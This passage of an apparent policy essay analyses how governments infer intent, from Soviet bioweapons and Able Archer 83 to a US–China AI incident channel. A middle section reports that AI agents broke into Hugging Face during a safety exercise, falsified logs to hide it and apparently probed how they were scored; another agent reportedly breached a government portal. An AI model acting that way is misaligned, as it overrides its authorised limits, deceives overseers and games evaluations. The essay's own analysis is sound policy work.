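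The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that openly made medicines and vaccines and secretly developed weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

American analysts had suspicions early on, and by 1975 newspapers were reporting that satellites had photographed plants that looked suited to making germ weapons. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological laboratory. In 1980 Washington said it suspected an accident at the laboratory. Moscow blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, so the outbreak alone could not show which explanation was right. Medical records could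 have helped, because breathing in anthrax and eating it damage the body differently, but the KGB had confiscated them.

Better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts offered civilian explanations for the equipment, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, about 17 years after the first public suspicions. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk and showed that most of the victims had been downwind of the military laboratory on a single day.

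A Soviet project with far more people than any AI laboratory kept its secret for some 15 years, which is a reason to doubt verification that relies on staff. But its employees had no protected way to report a breach and no regular contact with foreign inspectors, and Baker and colleagues would want staff to have both. Beijing and Washington might not allow either in their most secret laboratories.

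The programme also complicates the case for trusting Mikhail Gorbachev. While he was destroying missiles under inspection and withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe, germ weapons work continued under his government, and a senior colleague sent him a written account of it in May 1990. Observers would have been wrong to infer from the missile treaty that Moscow was keeping its other promises, or from the germ weapons that the missile cuts were a trick.

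Washington and London avoided the second mistake. They protested to Gorbachev in private in 1990 and kept negotiating with him about Germany and nuclear weapons, where they could check more of what he did. Trust over germ weapons never recovered. In 1992 Russia agreed to allow visits to its biological sites, but it never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed within a few years. Talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, partly over commercial secrets and research on defences against germ weapons. The American government has since judged that Russia still has an offensive programme, but it has no right to send inspectors to check.

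## Reading intent in a crisis that involves AI systems

In a crisis, a government may have only hours to decide whether a rival has attacked it, whereas Western governments had years to work out what the Soviet germ laboratories were for. The damage may also come from software that nobody in the rival's government knew was running.

### What changes in a crisis

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He was right. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the alarm. But he had to judge American intent from faulty satellite data and a belief about how Americans would start a war.

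Officials under that kind of pressure also tend to assume the worst. They start out more suspicious than usual, so the same evidence alarms them more. Waiting also feels more dangerous, because a second attack might destroy the radars or power stations they would need to respond.

In a crisis, governments may have to interpret acts that no leader ordered. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev might have decided to escalate, but Kennedy chose not to strike back at once. The same day, another U-2 on a flight to the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that his forces could have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

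AI could add to each of these problems. A company can run thousands of agents that work much faster than human hackers, and its government may first learn what they did from the victim. Leaders may also turn to language models for advice, and one model in Payne's wargames became far more aggressive in games with a deadline.

### Operation RYAN and Able Archer 83

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of his officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence began Operation RYAN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, to look for the preparations. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published the instructions that Moscow sent there in February 1983. They told officers to watch for:

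- lit windows and parked cars at government buildings outside working hours;
- unusual movements by senior officials and their families;
- more blood donation, and changes in the price that donors received;
- mass slaughter of cattle;
- signs that church leaders and bankers knew something, because Moscow expected the British government to warn them.

British blood donors are unpaid, so the price paid to them could not change. Most of the other signs had everyday causes, such as cleaners working in offices. Gordievsky reported that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Such reports would have arrived whether or not NATO was planning a war, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1.

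The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the secret American files in 1990, described a database of some 40,000 weighted items. Adding more items could not help much if the officers collecting them were looking only for signs of danger.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Earlier that year, Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced a plan for missile defence, and Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. New American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The exercise used new message formats and periods of radio silence, and simulated a war that reached the highest state of alert. The Soviet military put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on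 higher alert, with nuclear bombs ready. According to Gordievsky, Moscow also sent its officers abroad an urgent telegram that wrongly reported an alert at American bases. Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the American air forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert in response.

Nobody has settled how close this came to war. In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent conflict. The 1990 panel thought the agencies had been too complacent and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Nate Jones of the National Security Archive takes the danger seriously, but Simon Miles, who used East European archives for his 2020 article *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found that RYAN was still half built in 1983 and that Warsaw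 Pact forces followed the exercise without panic.

They disagree partly because they rely on different sources. The panel saw American intelligence that is still partly secret, while Miles worked from the files of Moscow's allies. The most important Soviet records, those of the Politburo and the General Staff for that week, remain closed. Andropov, the Soviet leader, was gravely ill in hospital. The panel and Miles also draw different conclusions from the same alert. A frightened government would arm aircraft during a rival's exercise, but a cautious one might too. The available evidence is stronger that commanders were preparing for a remote possibility than that leaders expected an attack.

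If Perroots had recommended a higher alert, the false telegram would have become true, and RYAN's watchers would have had a real alert to report. Reagan took the British accounts of Soviet fear seriously. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack.

A modern version of RYAN could watch power use at data centres, cancelled leave at laboratories and the travel of senior engineers. If its software checked 2,000 such indicators a day, and each gave a false alarm one day in 200, it would produce ten false alarms on an average quiet day. It would produce more during a crisis, when officials on both sides work late. Its analysts would need to look just as actively for evidence against an attack, such as the rival's officials leaving their children at school in the analysts'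 country.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. METR, a research group that tests AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the exercise scored the agents.

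Before the Hugging Face incident, an analyst who found falsified logs would reasonably have suspected a human attacker with something to hide. Suppose she starts with a 20% suspicion of a state attack and expects falsified logs in 80% of attacks but only 2% of accidents. Finding them raises her estimate to 91%. If the incident leads her to expect falsified logs in 30% of accidents, finding them raises her estimate only to 40%.

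The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company and Beijing had called Washington on 14 July, American officials could truthfully have denied all knowledge of the attack.

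Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. A Chinese ministry that found the same agent in its own records would have had more reason, especially because OpenAI has a contract with the American military. 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong financial news report, says that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, blamed the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's management rather than a group of agents, and said that laboratories can slow down whenever they like. He is probably right to treat the company as separate from the state, but an American official would have reason to say the same after a state attack.

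### Telling accident, theft and attack apart

A government that finds a rival's agents in its networks has at least three explanations to consider. The agents may have gone beyond their task by accident. Someone may have stolen the model, or hijacked an account that runs it. Or the rival's government may have ordered the intrusion. The table lists evidence that would help to distinguish these explanations.

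| Evidence | After an accident | After a theft | After a state attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agents ran | The developer's machines, during a test or a customer's job | Machines with no link to the developer | Rented or hijacked machines in several countries |
| Targets | Systems connected with the agents' task | Whatever the thief can sell or use | Systems of military value, or several vital ones together |
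| Timing | Unrelated to politics | Whenever the thief is ready | Before or during a military move |
| Instructions in the logs | An ordinary task | The thief's own orders | A list of targets |
| Effect of the developer shutting down its agents | The intrusion stops | The intrusion continues | The intrusion probably continues |
| The rival government's conduct | It shares records and helps to contain the damage | It reports the theft, perhaps late out of embarrassment | It delays, or its story does not fit the records |

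The shutdown is especially useful because the victim can see the result in its own network. Suppose a Chinese analyst initially assigns a probability of 70% to an accident, 10% to theft and 20% to a state attack. She thinks the intrusion would stop with the shutdown in 95% of accidents, 10% of thefts and 30% of attacks. If it stops, the probability of an accident rises to 90% and that of an attack falls to 8%. If it continues, the probability of an accident falls to 13%, while theft rises to 34% and attack to 53%.

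In a crisis, theft is the explanation officials could most easily forget. A third country might steal an American model and use it against China during a dispute over Taiwan, either to profit from the confusion or to start a conflict. An attacker can also fake most of the evidence in the table. A government that wanted its attack to look like an accident could run it from a company's test machines and stop the attack when the company shut the system down.

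### What a prompt notice is worth

Suppose an American company's AI agents break into a Chinese power company's network. Beijing initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington ordered the intrusion and, for simplicity, treats every other explanation as an accident. It expects Washington to send a prompt notice explaining the intrusion 60% of the time after an accident and 20% of the time after an attack.

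Out of 1,000 such incidents, 800 are accidents and 200 are attacks. Washington sends notices after 480 of the accidents and 40 of the attacks, so a notice should lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to about 8% (40 out of 520). Washington says nothing after the other 320 accidents and 160 attacks, so silence should raise the estimate from 20% to about 33% (160 out of 480).

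The result depends on how suspicious Beijing was to begin with.

| Suspicion before | After a notice | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (a calm year) | 2% | 10% |
| 20% (the example) | 8% | 33% |
| 50% (a military standoff) | 25% | 67% |

In a calm year, Beijing can dismiss the incident with or without a notice. In a standoff, a notice would halve its suspicion, but the remaining one-in-four chance of an attack might still be enough for it to retaliate. Silence is dangerous even in the example, where two-thirds of silent incidents are accidents, because a government that retaliated whenever it put the chance of an attack above 30% would retaliate after all of them.

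The 60% figure is optimistic for the first few days, since a government cannot explain an intrusion that its own companies have not yet noticed. If only 5% of accidents and 2% of attacks brought a notice within a day, a day's silence would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to only 20.5%. A fast domestic reporting system would produce more notices after accidents, which would make silence more suspicious.

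### How an attacker could use the channel

An attacker would know that notices calm the victim. If attackers sent them as often as innocent governments did, 60% of the time, Beijing's suspicion would stay at 20% whether or not it received one. If attackers always sent one, a notice should raise its suspicion to 200 out of 680, or 29%. An analyst who kept using the old figures would be in the worst position, because she would put the chance of an attack at 8% when it was 29%.

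An attacker could use a false notice both to lower suspicion and to ask for two days' patience while its agents spread. It might ask what the victim has found, and so learn which of its own agents are still hidden. It could also offer a software repair that opens another way in. Over a longer period, a state could let several harmless intrusions happen and apologise for each, so that the victim is used to apologies when the real attack comes.

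Beijing could learn more by asking for steps that would hurt an attacker more than an honest government, such as shutting the agents down at once, handing over their logs and listing the addresses they used. If 50% of governments would do all this after an accident and 5% after an attack, full cooperation would lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack from 20% to about 2%. But the logs would also reveal how the company's best models work, a trade-off between openness and security that is common in inspections. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that an incident channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

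Whatever the notice contains, the victim can disconnect the affected network and keep searching it. Those steps make sense after an accident, a theft or an attack, so the victim can take them without first determining intent.

### Three years of US–China talks

Washington and Beijing have discussed an emergency channel for AI on and off since November 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about the idea. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, four attendees told the newspaper.

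Americans still disagree about what that meant. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits as a trap, and that loss of control seemed remote to a country more interested in applying AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts the Chinese were so uninterested. He says Chinese laboratories have fallen behind because they lack computing power, not because Beijing planned it. China's conduct in Geneva fits both readings, so an analyst can learn little from it about whether Beijing wanted superintelligence.

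Biden and Xi reached an understanding in Lima in November 2024 that the Los Angeles Times describes as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The American statement at the time was narrower, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That would still allow AI to analyse warning data or recommend a response.

The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the AI talks with China until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed the American and Chinese governments. American officials explored a channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, but nobody signed anything, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

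Bessent raised the idea again with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in September. The two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks that month, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). At Xi's summit with Trump a few days later, the two sides announced a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and a channel for AI incidents. The American announcement did not specify which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

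On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

The dialogue has met at least once, in September, but it is unclear whether the November round took place. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first meeting of trade council*, China's commerce ministry announced that a new trade council had met by video that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate AI session by late November. Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that does not replace talks between officials to define an incident.

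The next day Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement after the talks. Trump also said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what these would cover or when they would apply.

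### What the two accounts show

The September announcements largely agree. Both governments reported a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and a further round in November, so both evidently wanted the world to know they were talking. The governments differ in how they describe the talks and what they hope will follow.

The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still called it AI in its announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the two countries' AI dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said Beijing wanted the United Nations to have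 a central role in governing AI (Anadolu Agency, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

These statements are consistent with the United States wanting warnings about accidents without rules for its own companies, and China wanting a say in the rules. Those positions make sense for a leader and a follower, because UN rules would probably bind the leader's laboratories first. China's commerce ministry also treats the dialogue as part of the trade talks. Beijing may hope to bring chip controls into any safety discussion, as it did in Geneva, or trade officials may have taken on the dialogue simply because they were already meeting.

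The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ more. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor military AI. The White House had not published its own account by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so Bessent is the main source for the military understanding.

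China's silence on the point is only mild evidence that Xi did not agree. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that he did, and that Beijing would leave a real spoken understanding out of its summary 60% of the time. Beijing would certainly leave out one that did not exist, so the omission lowers her estimate to 58%. Beijing might have left out a real understanding to avoid constraining its army, or because it thought "human control" already covered the matter.

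Bessent's description of the agreement is vague. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in an interview he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the second version, an AI system could start a minor operation by itself, and nobody has said whether a cyberattack counts as major. A person who approves a list of targets in ten seconds is also "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to keep the limits vague.

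In the same interview Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened the rules that stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) records Beijing's objections. A Chinese analyst would be right to give those rules more weight than the talk of guardrails, because the rules cost American companies sales. They are good evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead, but they provide little evidence of what it would do with the lead.

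### What the hotline and the naval agreement did

The Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly the US and Soviet governments communicated. One of Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach Kennedy, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and each side wrote in its own language so that the receiver's translators could work from the exact words.

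The hotline proved most useful for explaining actions that looked alarming. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israel attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American warplanes heading for the area were going to help the ship, which Soviet radar operators could not have learned by tracking the planes. Leaders could also lie over the hotline. When Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited his troops in, although Soviet commandos had just killed the Afghan president.

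The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 addressed dangerous harassment between American and Soviet crews. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* had collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other and banned them from aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing vessels. It also established signals for ships to use and an annual meeting for the navies to review complaints. Dangerous incidents became less common, although better relations in the early 1970s probably helped.

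The rules also made intent easier to read. Before 1972 a Soviet captain who aimed his guns at an American ship might have been doing it for his own amusement. Afterwards he was either disobeying his own navy or carrying out a new order, and American officers could ask Soviet ones which it was. The agreement could not stop deliberate acts. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to the American ships passing through its territorial waters.

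The AI channel has neither the hotline's practice nor the naval agreement's rules.

| | 1963 hotline | 1972 naval agreement | US–China AI channel, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who communicates | Heads of government, through staff on duty at all hours | Ships' crews, naval attachés and admirals | Treasury and trade officials did the negotiating; no operators announced |
| What prompts a message | The leaders' judgement | Listed manoeuvres and dangerous exercises | No published definition of an incident |
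| Shared terms | Written messages in the sender's language | An agreed table of signals | Two names for the technology |

Triolo suggested to VOA that one trigger for using the channel could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country. Kyle Chan would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would keep trivial reports off the line, but by the time a hospital shut down, the victim would already be angry and looking for someone to blame. Triolo's threshold would bring the explanation sooner. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants both leaders to be told quickly of any incident that touches nuclear command systems.

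Triolo also said that both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and that each would need technical staff for the channel, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. These staff would have to understand logs well enough to notice when an explanation did not fit, which a trade official could not do. China's foreign ministry said in September that both sides would sign a memorandum on crisis communications (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*), so the two militaries may get their own arrangement. If it is separate from the AI channel, officers could be discussing an intrusion that engineers on the AI channel had already explained.

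Crisis messages have to be short, so their terms need to be clear. The White House uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only systems that far surpass people. If an American message said that a "super intelligence" had escaped its operators, a Chinese duty officer might report the loss of control that *Qiushi* warned about, even though the sender meant a malfunctioning shopping agent.

Beijing may also fail to answer. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near Hainan island, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American analysts should therefore treat Chinese silence as much weaker evidence of an attack than the worked example suggests. Operators on the 1963 hotline sent each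 other test messages every hour. A similar routine on the AI channel would at least let each government check before a crisis whether the other was responding.
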